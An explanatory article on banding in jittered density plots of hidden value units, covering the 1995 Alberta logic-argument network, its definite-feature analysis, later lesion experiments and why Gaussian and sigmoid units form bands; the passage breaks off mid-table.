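# Banding in activation density plots of value-unit networks

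## Hidden units, and the unit with a Gaussian response

Banding is a pattern in the activity of certain small artificial neural networks. These networks contain hidden units, the processing units between the inputs and outputs. If a researcher plots the strength of one hidden unit's response to each training example as a dot along a line, the dots often gather into clusters, called bands, with empty space between them. Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three colleagues described bands in 1995 in a network that judged simple logical arguments, and found that the examples in a band usually had some nameable property in common.

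The work belongs to connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models thinking with neural networks. Many connectionists at the time doubted that anyone could explain how a trained network performed its task, and bands gave researchers a way to find out. The networks had an unusual component, the value unit, whose response follows a narrow bell-shaped curve.

### Layers, weights and training

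The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three classes of units. Input units receive information, output units hold the result, and hidden units are in between. In a model of a whole nervous system, the input units would correspond to sensory neurons, the output units to motor neurons, and the hidden units to all other neurons.

Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. The receiving unit's net input is the sum of these weighted signals. Suppose three input units have activities of 1, 0 and 1, and their connections to a hidden unit have weights of 0.5, −2 and 1. The hidden unit's net input is then 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. A formula called the activation function converts the net input into the unit's activity, which the unit passes to the next layer.

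Dawson describes the usual procedure for training a network's weights in his chapter *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* (2018). The researcher starts with small random weights, presents a pattern whose correct answer is known, and subtracts the network's output from that answer to get the error. A learning rule then adjusts the weights so that the same pattern will produce a smaller error next time. Hidden units have no target outputs, so the rule sends the output errors backward through the connections to calculate each hidden unit's share. One pass through all the patterns is called a sweep. Training ends when every output is close enough to its target. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) required an activity of at least 0.9 where the correct answer was 1 and at most 0.1 where it was 0.

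Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* describes the hope that hidden units would come to represent important features of the task. The learning rule does not specify which features.

### The complaint about unreadable networks

By the end of the 1980s connectionists had built many working networks but could rarely explain how they worked. In a 1989 paper on trimming surplus units from networks, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky remarked that networks are like brains in that when you open them up, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Dawson and Medler (1996) quote this line in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, along with Mark Seidenberg's 1993 claim that if a simulation is meant to clarify existing theoretical ideas, connectionist models "obscure them". Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* also cites D. Robinson (1992), who thought that researchers might "have to accept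 the inexplicable nature of mature networks".

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of such theories, although they may help researchers to develop theories. Dawson's chapter on *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* gives much of the reasoning behind this view. Networks are in principle so powerful that it is no surprise when one learns a task, so anything worth knowing must lie in the method it arrived at. A researcher who cannot describe that method has replaced one thing he does not understand, the mind, with another, the network. In 1971, John Dutton and William Starbuck gave the name Bonini's paradox to this problem, in which a simulation is as hard to understand as the thing it simulates.

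Berkeley reads McCloskey's objection as holding only if nobody can analyse trained networks in detail. On that reading, analysing some would answer the objection, and Dawson's laboratory at the University of Alberta set out to do so. McCloskey's abstract, however, states the objection without this condition. Read literally, it implies that even a fully readable network would only be raw material for a theory that someone still had to write.

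### Two activation functions

The Alberta group's networks differed from the standard ones in a single component, the activation function. The most common choice in connectionist work was the logistic function:

activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net − θ)))

Here *net* is the net input and θ is the unit's bias, which works like a threshold. Activity is close to 0 for very low net inputs, reaches 0.5 when net input equals θ, and approaches 1 as net input rises further. The curve is S-shaped, so the unit is called a sigmoid unit. Dawson calls such a unit an integration device.

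A value unit has a Gaussian activation function, which Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, gives in this form:

activity = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

Activity is 1 when net input equals the preferred value μ, and it falls towards 0 on both sides. Dawson describes the curve as having a standard deviation of 1, but this must be a mistake. With π as the constant in the exponent, the standard deviation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, while the height of the peak and the area under the curve are both 1. Anyone reproducing the networks from Dawson's description would make the curve about two and a half times too wide.

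The table gives the activity of each unit at several net inputs, measured from θ for the sigmoid unit and from μ for the value unit.

| Net input minus θ or μ | Sigmoid unit | Value unit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

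A sigmoid unit that is fully on stays on as its net input increases. In *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, Dawson gives the example that net inputs of 6 and 600 produce practically the same activity. A value unit, by contrast, reaches at least half its maximum activity only when its net input is within about 0.47 of μ. Dawson calls the sigmoid unit an integration device, and takes both that name and "value unit" from a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Dana Ballard. The name "value unit" fits because high activity means that the unit's net input is at or near one particular value.

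The practical difference shows up in exclusive or (XOR), a logic problem whose output is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The four possible input patterns can be drawn as the corners of a square. The two that should turn the unit on sit at opposite corners, as do the two that should leave it off. A single sigmoid unit makes one straight cut across the square and turns on to one side of it, but no single cut separates the two pairs. The standard remedy is to add hidden units. A value unit can solve the problem alone because it makes two parallel cuts and responds to the patterns between them.

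Dawson reports a network that learned XOR after 50 sweeps with no hidden units. Both weights were −0.87 and μ was −0.86. With one input on, the net input is −0.87, almost equal to μ, and the formula gives an activity of 1.00. With neither on, the net input is 0 and the activity is about 0.10. With both on, the net input is −1.74 and the activity is about 0.09.

### A learning rule for a curve with a peak

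The standard learning rule had to be modified for such units. The standard rule reduces the total squared error, the sum of (t − a)² over all patterns and output units, where *t* is the target activity and *a* is the actual activity. It changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the current net input. When the slope is close to zero, the weight hardly changes, however large the error.

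For a value unit the slope is −2π(net − μ) · exp(−π(net − μ)²). At a distance of 2 from μ its size has fallen to about 0.00004, while a sigmoid unit at the same distance from θ still has a slope of about 0.1. If a value unit should be on for some pattern but its net input is 2 units away from μ, its error is as large as it can be, yet the rule makes practically no correction. If most of the targets in the training set are 0, a unit that stays off for every pattern already has a fairly low total error, and training can stall there.

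Dawson and his colleague Schopflocher published their solution in 1992. They added a second term to the quantity that training reduces, which Dawson writes out as follows:

E = Σ(t − a)² + Σ t(net − μ)²

Because *t* multiplies the new term, the term counts only for patterns that should turn the unit on. For those patterns, it penalises the distance between the net input and μ directly, without going through the activation function. Patterns that should leave the unit off don't need this penalty, since any net input far enough from μ on either side keeps the unit off.

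The change to a weight then becomes

Δw = η(δ − ε) · (activity of the sending unit)

where η is the learning rate, δ is the old correction (error times slope) and ε = t(net − μ) is the new one. In the stalled case above, δ is about −0.00004 and ε is 2, so nearly the whole correction comes from the added term. That term is strongest far from μ, just where the old one fails, and it fades as the net input approaches its target. The same rule trains μ, treating it as the weight from an input unit that is always on. Hidden units have no targets, so the new term can reach them only through the errors that the output units send back.

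Dawson and Medler report that value-unit networks learn faster when one straight cut cannot separate the classes, generalise better, and scale better to larger problems. According to *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, they learn many problems much faster than sigmoid networks and tend to need fewer hidden units for complex ones. Berkeley says only that there is some evidence for advantages "under certain conditions". These judgements all come from people who developed the architecture or worked closely with it. The saving in hidden units is easy to believe for problems built like XOR, where each value unit replaces two thresholds, but the XOR case gives no reason to expect it where one threshold is enough.

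A smaller hidden layer makes a network easier to interpret because there are fewer units to explain. Dawson's policy was to look for the smallest network that could learn each task.

### Value units and radial basis units

Another well-known kind of unit also has a Gaussian response, and the two are easy to confuse. A radial basis unit stores a centre, which is a complete input pattern, and its activity depends on how far the current input lies from that centre. With the same constant as before, for ease of comparison, its formula is

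activity = exp(−π‖x − c‖²)

where **x** is the whole input, **c** is the stored centre and ‖x − c‖ is the distance between them. A value unit first collapses the input into one number, the weighted sum, and then measures how far that number is from μ.

A value unit with two inputs, both weights at 1 and μ at 1, receives a net input of 1 from the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and has an activity of 1.00 for both, although they differ in every position. It has the same activity for (40, −39). A radial basis unit centred on (1, 0) has an activity of 1.00 for that pattern, about 0.002 for (0, 1), and effectively zero for (40, −39). The radial basis unit's activity depends on how close the input pattern is to its centre, while the value unit's depends only on how close the weighted sum is to μ.

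The inputs that excite a radial basis unit fill a ball around its centre, whereas those that excite a value unit fill an unbounded slab between two parallel planes. Dawson (2013), in *Mind, Body, World*, illustrates the middle of the slab as a plane perpendicular to the unit's weight vector, and any pattern in that plane triggers the unit. Changing μ moves the plane along the direction of the weight vector. Because the slab is unbounded, two patterns can be far apart in it and still produce identical activity, so it is worth asking what the patterns at a given level of activity have in common.

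### The jittered density plot

After training, a researcher freezes the weights, presents every training pattern once more and records the activity each pattern produces in each hidden unit. This lets the researcher see a unit's responses to the whole training set at once. Dawson and Medler liken the procedure to wiretapping, and Berkeley compares it to how neuroscientists record from single cells in a brain.

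Each hidden unit then gets its own jittered density plot, a one-dimensional scatter plot with one dot per pattern. A dot's horizontal position gives the unit's activity for that pattern, and its vertical position is random. This random scatter, or jitter, separates dots that would otherwise overlap because their patterns produce the same activity. The plot for the XOR unit described above would have four dots, at 0.09, 0.10, 1.00 and 1.00, and only the jitter would keep the last two apart. Jitter is far more necessary in a larger study, such as Dawson and Medler's, which trained a network on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms and so has 8,124 dots in each plot.

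Piercey and Dawson credit the plot to a 1983 book on statistical graphics by John Chambers, William Cleveland, Beat Kleiner and Paul Tukey, who used it for ordinary data rather than for neural networks.

A histogram would show much the same distribution by counting the patterns that fall into successive intervals of activity. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), part of a manual for network-analysis software, offers both displays. The histogram makes cluster size easier to judge, but it can hide a narrow gap between two clusters if the gap falls within a single interval, and a person looking for bands needs to find those gaps.

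Gunay also lets the user plot a unit's net input instead of its activity. For a sigmoid unit, this changes only the spacing between dots, since a higher net input always means a higher activity. For a value unit, it can change which dots lie together. Net inputs of μ − 0.5 and μ + 0.5 both produce an activity of 0.46, so patterns that are a full unit apart in a plot of net input share a position in a plot of activity.

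## The logic network of 1995

The Alberta group first described bands in a network that judged whether short arguments were logically valid, a task people usually think of as manipulating symbols. Textbooks already state the rules for this, so the analysts could compare the network's method with those rules.

### The arguments and their coding

*Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) describes how Bechtel and Abrahamsen devised the arguments for the book's first edition of 1991. Bechtel taught logic, and he noticed that his students seemed to learn its rules gradually and confused similar forms of argument. Many who were struggling copied out a template of each form and compared new arguments with it. Even on fairly straightforward tests, error rates of 25 percent were not unusual. Bechtel and Abrahamsen took this as a sign that judging arguments might be a kind of pattern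 recognition, which networks do well.

The problem set has 12 forms of argument, each with two premises and a conclusion. Six are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and the other six are invalid.

| Type | Valid form | Invalid form |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p, then q; p; therefore q | If p, then q; q; therefore p |
| Modus tollens | If p, then q; not q; therefore not p | If p, then q; not p; therefore not q |
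| Alternative syllogism, type 1 | p or q; not p; therefore q | p or q; p; therefore not q |
| Alternative syllogism, type 2 | p or q; not q; therefore p | p or q; q; therefore not p |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 1 | Not both p and q; p; therefore not q | Not both p and q; not p; therefore q |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 2 | Not both p and q; q; therefore not p | Not both p and q; not q; therefore p |

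The letters p and q stand for two different sentences chosen from A, B, C and D, which gives 12 ordered pairs. Each sentence may be negated or not, which gives four versions of each pair. Each of the 12 forms therefore has 48 arguments, for a total of 576. Each of the three connectives (IF...THEN, OR, and NOT BOTH...AND) occurs in four forms and therefore in 192 arguments. The network has to classify each argument as one of four types and as valid or invalid, so there are eight possible answers.

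An argument is presented to the network as 14 bits, one per input unit. Each letter takes two bits (A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00), preceded by a bit that is 1 if the letter is negated and 0 otherwise. The coding below is for one of the book's examples, "if A, then not C; not C; therefore A".

| Part of the argument | Content | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First premise, first letter | A | 0 01 |
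| First premise, connective | IF...THEN | 11 |
| First premise, second letter | not C | 1 11 |
| Second premise | not C | 1 11 |
| Conclusion | A | 0 01 |

This is an invalid modus ponens, since both premises could be true while A is false. The correct response gives the argument's type on two output units and its validity on the third. Each letter has only one negation bit, so double negations have to cancel. If q is "not C", then "not q" is C.

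Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network had two hidden layers of ten sigmoid units each. They split the arguments into three sets of 192 and trained the network on the first set for 3,000 sweeps, after which it classified all of that set correctly. It also classified 139 of the 192 new arguments in the second set correctly, which is 72 percent, although the book gives 76 percent. Guessing would have produced about 12.5 percent. After another 5,000 sweeps on the first two sets, it missed four of those 384 arguments and classified 161 of the 192 in the third set correctly, or 84 percent.

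Bechtel and Abrahamsen thought the network performed about as well as their average student. But even slow students need only a few hundred practice problems, and the network had gone through 576,000 in its first round of training alone. Bechtel and Abrahamsen did not analyse its hidden units, and they acknowledged that without doing so they could not say exactly how it solved the problem.

### From dots to definite features

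In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues (1995) gave the same problems to a network of value units. Like Bechtel and Abrahamsen's network, it had 14 inputs and three outputs, but it solved the problems with a single layer of ten hidden units, numbered 0 to 9.

Berkeley divides the analysis into five steps. The first is to train a network of value units on the task. The training set contained all 576 arguments, which left none for testing the network on unfamiliar ones. The second step is to record the hidden units' activity, and the third is to draw their jittered density plots. The fourth is to mark the bands on each plot. Berkeley considers this arguably the most crucial step, because the later steps depend on which arguments the analyst has grouped together.

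The fifth step is to go back to the inputs and look for what the arguments in each band have in common. Berkeley uses the term "definite feature" for two kinds of shared property. A unary definite feature is a bit that has the same value in every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of bits that are always equal or always opposite. For example, if a band held the patterns 1010, 1100 and 1011, the first bit would be a unary feature because it is always 1, and the second and third bits would form a binary feature because they are always opposite. The fourth bit varies and has no fixed relation to the others, so it yields no definite feature.

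Features like these translate easily into statements about arguments. If the two connective bits are always 0 and 1, the connective is always OR. If the two bits for one letter always equal the two bits for another, both positions always hold the same letter. If two negation bits are always equal, the letters are either both negated or both not negated, which Berkeley calls having the same "sign".

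However, the search covers only constant bits and perfectly related pairs, so it misses some simple properties. For example, a band might contain every argument whose first letter is A, B or C, and none whose first letter is D. Neither bit is constant across the codes 01, 10 and 11, and the two bits are neither always equal nor always opposite, so an analyst would find no definite feature.

### Three hidden units

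The density plot for hidden unit 8 had three clearly separate bands.

| Band | Arguments | Mean activity | Connective bits | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 01 | The connective is OR |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 11 | The connective is IF...THEN |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 10 | The connective is NOT BOTH...AND |

Each connective occurs in 192 arguments, so each band contains all the arguments with one connective and no others. Berkeley concludes that the unit acted as a connective detector.

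That conclusion depends partly on where the analyst draws the lines between bands. The mean activities of the OR and IF...THEN bands are only 0.08 apart. An analyst who treated them as a single band would find 384 arguments whose second connective bit is always 1, and would report that unit 8 separates NOT BOTH...AND from everything else, which is true but less complete. The exact match between the three bands and the connectives is a good reason to prefer three, because a badly placed line would have put some arguments in the wrong band.

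Berkeley warns that unit 8 was not typical. In many of the other units, such as unit 3, the bands had complicated sets of features that differed a good deal from one band to the next, and the unit as a whole was hard to label.

| Band | Arguments, as printed | Median activity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | No definite features |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is OR; the first letter of the first premise is negated and is the same letter as the conclusion; the second letter is the same as in the second premise; the second premise and conclusion are not negated |
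| C | 86 | 0.99 | The first letter of the first premise is the same as in the conclusion; the second letter is the same as in the second premise |

The printed counts add up to 554, which is 22 short of 576. The error is most likely in band C, where changing 86 to 108 would give the right total. The design of the problem set supports this correction, because every combination of form and signs occurs with 12 different pairs of letters. If a unit responds to how the letters match and ignores which letters they are, the size of each of its bands should be a multiple of 12. This is true of 456, 12 and 108, but not of 86.

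The definite features of band B fit only one kind of argument, an invalid alternative syllogism of the form "not-X or Y; Y; therefore X." There are 12 ways of choosing X and Y, so the training set contains exactly 12 such arguments. The band also holds 12, so it contains every argument with these features and no others.

The definite features explain band C much less well. Its two features are equivalent, because the second premise and the conclusion always use the two letters of the first premise, one each. If the conclusion has the first letter, the second premise must have the second. All the arguments in band C have this letter match, but so do half of all the arguments, 288 in total. Even with the corrected count, bands B and C together hold only 120 arguments, so at least 168 of the 288 must be in band A, where the unit's activity is practically zero. Some other feature, missing from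 the list of definite features, must determine which of the 288 excite the unit.

Bands like A, which lay close to zero and had no definite features, were common in the network. Berkeley and his colleagues concluded that such bands collected the patterns that the other bands were not sensitive to.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a third unit, number 7, whose activity clustered around 0.06, 0.54 and 0.99. The middle band contained the arguments with IF...THEN or OR. The NOT BOTH...AND arguments fell in the low band if their second proposition was negated and in the high band if it was not. (The book joins the conditions on connective and negation with "and/or", but only "and" puts each argument in a single band.) The "second proposition" appears to mean the second letter of the first premise. No other unit was sensitive to its negation.

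The 1995 paper reported featural interpretations for almost all of the bands. By Bechtel and Abrahamsen's count, two of the ten units had bands that nobody could interpret, while the other eight were sensitive to the connective in some way. Information about the connective was therefore spread across several units, even though unit 8 alone separated all three connectives. Most units combined this information with other properties, and most properties affected several units.

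### The network's rule for modus ponens

No unit identified an argument by itself, so the analysts also looked at all ten units together. Every valid modus ponens produced activity in band B for units 2, 7 and 8 and in band A for the other seven. For unit 8, band B is the band for IF...THEN.

The results for units 3 and 7 also fit the bands described above. A valid modus ponens repeats the first letter of the first premise in the second premise, which rules out bands B and C of unit 3 and leaves band A. If the letters for unit 7 run from low activity to high, as they do for units 3 and 8, its band B is the middle one, which contains arguments with IF...THEN or OR.

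Berkeley compares the properties associated with this pattern, which he calls the network's "rule", with the textbook rule for modus ponens.

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is IF...THEN | Yes | Yes |
| The first letter of the first premise is the letter of the second premise | Yes | Yes |
| The second letter of the first premise is the letter of the conclusion | Yes | Yes |
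| The first letter has the same sign in both premises | Yes | Yes |
| The second letter has the same sign in the first premise and the conclusion | Yes | No |

The argument "if A, then B; A; therefore not B" meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, so the textbook rule rejects it and the network's rule does not. Berkeley attributes the difference to the restricted training set. Only two of the 12 forms have IF...THEN as the connective and repeat the first letter in the second premise: the valid modus ponens, which affirms p and concludes q, and the invalid modus tollens, which denies p and concludes "not q". In these forms, the sign of the second premise determines the sign of the conclusion. No argument in the set affirms p and concludes "not q", so checking the sign of the conclusion would never have improved the network's answers.

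Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account of unit 7 fits this explanation. If unit 7 was the only unit sensitive to the sign of the second letter, and only when the connective was NOT BOTH...AND, the network had no evident way to compare that sign with the conclusion's in a modus ponens. A direct test would be to give the trained network "if A, then B; A; therefore not B" and see whether it output "valid modus ponens". Berkeley reports no such test.

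The third condition in the table is also redundant in this training set, because if the second premise uses the first letter, the conclusion has to use the second letter. The connective, the first letter match and the first sign match are therefore enough to pick out the 48 valid modus ponens arguments. The network's rule also lists the other letter match because any band whose members all share one match will show both. When two properties always occur together, definite features can't show whether a unit's weights depend on one, the other or both. This partly explains why the network's rule closely resembles the textbook rule, which has five conditions, although only three are needed here.

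The band pattern still reliably identifies the valid modus ponens arguments, because no other argument in the training set can produce it. Any argument that produced the pattern would have all the definite features of the ten bands, and only the 48 valid modus ponens arguments meet the four conditions in the network's rule.

Some other regularities looked less like textbook logic, such as the default rules that Bechtel and Abrahamsen mention. One of these rules treats an argument with OR as a valid alternative syllogism if it has no other salient features. A person using this rule would look for signs of invalidity and accept the argument if they found none. Band B of unit 3, which responds strongly to one invalid kind of alternative syllogism, is the sort of detector this rule would need.

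In *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997), Dawson, Medler and Berkeley took these findings to show that the inside of a connectionist network can look very classical, that is, much like a system that manipulates symbols. Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that the network approximated rules but deny that it was itself a set of rules. For them, its most distinctive quality was how easily an analyst could see what its units responded to.

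### Chance, judgement and a sample of one

If a band contains only a few arguments, they are likely to share some features by chance. Two arguments drawn at random will match on about half of their 14 bits, and each match would count as a unary definite feature.

This problem disappears quickly as bands grow. Suppose that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that a given bit is 0 in all of *k* random patterns is (1/2)^*k*, and the chance that it is 1 in all of them is the same, so the chance that it is constant is 2^(1−*k*). The chance that two given bits are always equal or always opposite is also 2^(1−*k*). With 14 bits there are 91 pairs, so accidental binary features are more common than unary ones.

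| Patterns in the band | Constant bits expected by chance (of 14) | Fixed pairs expected by chance (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

A band of four arguments would probably have about a dozen definite features by chance alone. In a band of 12, even one such feature would be surprising. Band B of unit 3 has 12 arguments and at least five constant bits, two for the connective and three for the signs. The bands of unit 8 have 192 arguments each, so chance could not plausibly explain their definite features.

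The bits in the logic problems do not quite meet the formula's assumptions. Each connective bit is 1 in two thirds of the arguments, which raises its chance of being constant across 12 random arguments from about 0.0005 to about 0.008. The letters also depend on one another, so a single coincidence can produce several binary features at once. Neither makes much difference to a band of 12.

A more serious weakness of the calculation is that bands are never random samples. A hidden unit's activity depends on a weighted sum of the input bits, and inputs with similar sums may well share some bits even if the network has learned nothing. Comparing the trained network's bands with its bands before training would show how many of the features came from learning.

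Marking bands also requires judgement. The five steps set no minimum width for a gap or number of dots for a band, so two analysts could divide the same plot differently. *Generate Inputs Sets* (Gunay, 2000), another page of the network-analysis manual, lists clustering, which a computer can do, alongside banding as a way to sort the inputs. Clustering makes the result easier to repeat, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the data. This choice hardly matters for unit 8, because the features confirm the division. It matters more for a unit with many small bands, where a few extra lines could produce groups small enough to have accidental features.

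The published analysis describes one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second network could reach the same answers but divide the work differently among its hidden units. The 1995 results show that a network of value units can find a readable solution to the logic problems, but not how often this happens or whether a connective detector like unit 8 would appear again.

### Removing hidden units

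A second network trained on the same arguments provides some evidence on the last point. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) asked how safely neuroscientists can infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damaging it. They trained a value-unit network with nine hidden units, then disabled one unit at a time by forcing its activity to zero for every argument. Disabling units can also show whether a network relies on the properties that an analyst reads from them, whereas a definite feature shows only that a property goes together with a level of activity.

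The table shows how many arguments of each type the network got wrong after losing each unit.

| Unit removed | Alternative syllogism (of 192) | Disjunctive syllogism (of 192) | Modus ponens (of 96) | Modus tollens (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| H2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| H3 | 66 | 59 | 9 | 58 |
| H4 | 67 | 0 | 48 | 21 |
| H5 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
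| H7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

H6 is the clearest case. An analysis that clustered arguments by their activity in the intact network had identified H6 as a detector for the connective NOT BOTH...AND. Without H6, the network failed on all 192 arguments with that connective and made no other mistakes. So a unit specialised for a connective did develop in a second network.

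Analysis of the intact network had shown that H5 was tuned to both IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND. Removing H5, however, made the network fail on every IF...THEN argument and on nothing else, so an observer who saw only the damage would call H5 an IF...THEN detector. Medler and colleagues concluded that there was no one-to-one match between a unit's internal structure and the effects of removing it, and they advised neuroscientists to be careful about assigning functions from damage alone.

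How the units were disabled may explain some of the mismatch. Zero is often close to one of a value unit's normal bands. Forcing unit 8 of the 1995 network to zero would change its activity by an average of 0.03 for OR arguments, 0.11 for IF...THEN arguments and 0.82 for NOT BOTH...AND arguments. Most of the resulting errors would presumably involve NOT BOTH...AND, even though the unit separates all three connectives. Something similar could have happened with H5. Another possibility is that H6 supplied enough information about NOT BOTH...AND for the network to manage without H5. Replacing a unit's activity with its average over all the arguments, or shuffling its activities among them, would help distinguish these explanations.

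Medler and colleagues found no internal structure in H8, and removing it caused no errors. Bechtel and Abrahamsen suggested that the bands nobody could interpret in the 1995 network might have helped it in ways too subtle for a few simple rules to capture, but H8, at least, contributed nothing that the other eight units could not supply. Medler and colleagues found a similar result in a network they trained to copy eight bits but flip the last three whenever the first four were all the same. Three of its 16 hidden units had no structure that they could interpret, and removing any one of the three did no substantial harm.

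Removing other hidden units from the logic network mostly had less selective effects than removing H5 or H6. Removing H3 caused errors on all four argument types, and removing any of the first five units impaired performance on modus ponens. This agrees with the 1995 analysis, in which a valid modus ponens could be recognised from a combination of bands across the hidden layer.

Medler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of nine sigmoid units and again found two units whose removal had contrasting effects. Without H2, the network made no mistakes on NOT BOTH...AND arguments but got 167 of the 192 OR arguments wrong. Without H8, it made no mistakes on OR arguments but got 144 of the NOT BOTH...AND arguments wrong. Removing either unit also caused many errors on IF...THEN arguments. In this network, the errors corresponded well to the analysis of the intact units, which had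 found that H2 detected IF...THEN and OR, and H8 detected IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND.

Removing a sigmoid unit caused an average of 194 errors of about ten different kinds, compared with 121 errors of five kinds for a value unit. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant. A standard two-sample test on the published figures supports the difference in kinds of error (*t* is about 3.4) but not the difference in total errors (*t* is about 1.8, with 2.1 needed at the 5 percent level). Each set of figures also comes from a single network, so even the difference in kinds of error may be due more to those two networks than to the type of unit.

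## How a Gaussian unit sorts its inputs into bands, and whether sigmoid units do

Berkeley writes that he and his colleagues designed their method specifically for value units. Dawson explains in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* that these units are easier to interpret because a value unit responds only to very particular combinations of input features, while a sigmoid unit turns on whenever enough features are present. This is a fair summary, but it overstates the contrast. Bands have three causes. Binary inputs limit the number of different net inputs a unit can receive, a Gaussian response calls for weights that cancel each other out, and the flat ends of the Gaussian curve give the remaining patterns activations near zero. Some of these causes also apply to sigmoid units, and some sigmoid units have clear bands too.

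### Few possible net inputs

Every input bit in the logic network is 0 or 1, so a hidden unit's net input is the sum of the weights on the bits that are 1. A unit with *k* non-zero weights has at most 2^*k* possible net inputs, which is four for two weights and 16 for four. With 14 non-zero weights the maximum is 16,384, so each of the 576 arguments could have a different net input, and the density plot could show no distinct bands. Binary inputs therefore produce bands only if most of the weights are close to zero or many of the sums coincide. For example, if all 14 weights were equal, the sum would depend only on how many bits were 1 and would have just 15 possible values.

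Two nonzero weights are enough to reproduce the mean activity of all three bands of unit 8, the connective detector in the 1995 network: 0.22 on the first connective bit and −1.09 on the second, with μ at −0.03.

| Connective | Bits | Net input | Net input minus μ | Value unit | Sigmoid unit with θ = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT BOTH...AND | 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| IF...THEN | 11 | −0.87 | −0.84 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
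| OR | 01 | −1.09 | −1.06 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

These numbers are an illustration worked backwards from the published activities, not the trained weights. Because the Gaussian curve is symmetric, eight different combinations of two weights and μ would give the same three activities. One alternative is weights of 0.22 and −0.59 with μ at 0.47.

The last column of the table gives the activity of a sigmoid unit with the same two weights, centred on the same point. This activity also has three levels, and each level contains the same arguments as before. An analyst who drew the unit's density plot would find three bands and identify the unit as a connective detector. Either kind of unit will therefore produce bands if it has few possible net inputs.

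A sigmoid unit's bands lie closer together than a Gaussian unit's. The Gaussian curve has a maximum slope of about 1.5, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid curve, so the same difference in net input can appear up to six times as wide in a value unit's plot. The weights on irrelevant bits are rarely exactly zero, so they spread each band out a little, which makes the sigmoid unit's narrower gaps easier to overlook.

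However, separate levels alone don't make a unit readable. Baluja (2018), in *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations*, trained networks whose hidden units each computed the hyperbolic tangent, a sigmoid curve running from −1 to 1, and rounded the result to one of a fixed number of levels. On one task, the networks classified points on a checkerboard as black or red. With four hidden layers of 50 units each, networks with four-level units classified 98.4 percent of the points correctly, the same as networks without rounding. With two-level units, the figure was 89.8 percent.

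The rounding guarantees that a density plot of any of these units would have perfectly distinct bands. But it doesn't ensure that the points in a band share a property that can be named. That happens only if the weights give related inputs the same sum.

Using few levels increased the error of Baluja's networks more when they had to approximate a smooth surface. With two hidden layers of ten units, the error was 13.72 for units with two levels, 0.71 for units with 256 levels and 0.54 for units with no rounding. A network can classify inputs with coarse levels, but finer levels help it produce a continuous quantity. The logic network was a classifier, so finely graded activity was largely unnecessary.

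### Weights that cancel

A value unit reaches an activity of 0.9 only when its net input is within 0.18 of μ, while a sigmoid unit reaches 0.9 for any net input at least 2.2 above θ. If several different inputs should all produce high activity, a sigmoid unit's weights only have to bring their net inputs past a threshold, but a value unit's weights have to give them nearly the same net input.

A unit that detects whether two letters are the same has to do this. In the logic problems, A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights on the two bits of the first letter, and *w*₃ and *w*₄ the weights on the two bits of the second. For the unit to be fully on for each matching pair, the following must hold:

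- A and A: *w*₂ + *w*₄ = μ
- B and B: *w*₁ + *w*₃ = μ
- C and C: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ = μ

Adding the first two lines gives a total of 2μ for the four weights. The third line gives their total as μ, so μ must be 0, which makes *w*₃ = −*w*₁ and *w*₄ = −*w*₂. The pair D and D also fits, because its net input of 0 equals μ. If no other bits affect the unit, a perfect same-letter detector must therefore have weights that cancel, so it effectively subtracts one letter from the other.

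With weights of 0.3, 0.6, −0.3 and −0.6, the first letter adds 0 for D, 0.3 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.9 for C, and the second letter subtracts the same amounts. The last column below gives the size each band would have if the unit compared the first letter of the first premise with the letter of the conclusion across all 576 logic problems.

| Net input, ignoring sign | Activity | Pairs of letters, in either order | Arguments |
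|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | A and A, B and B, C and C, D and D | 288 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | A and B, A and C, B and D | 144 |
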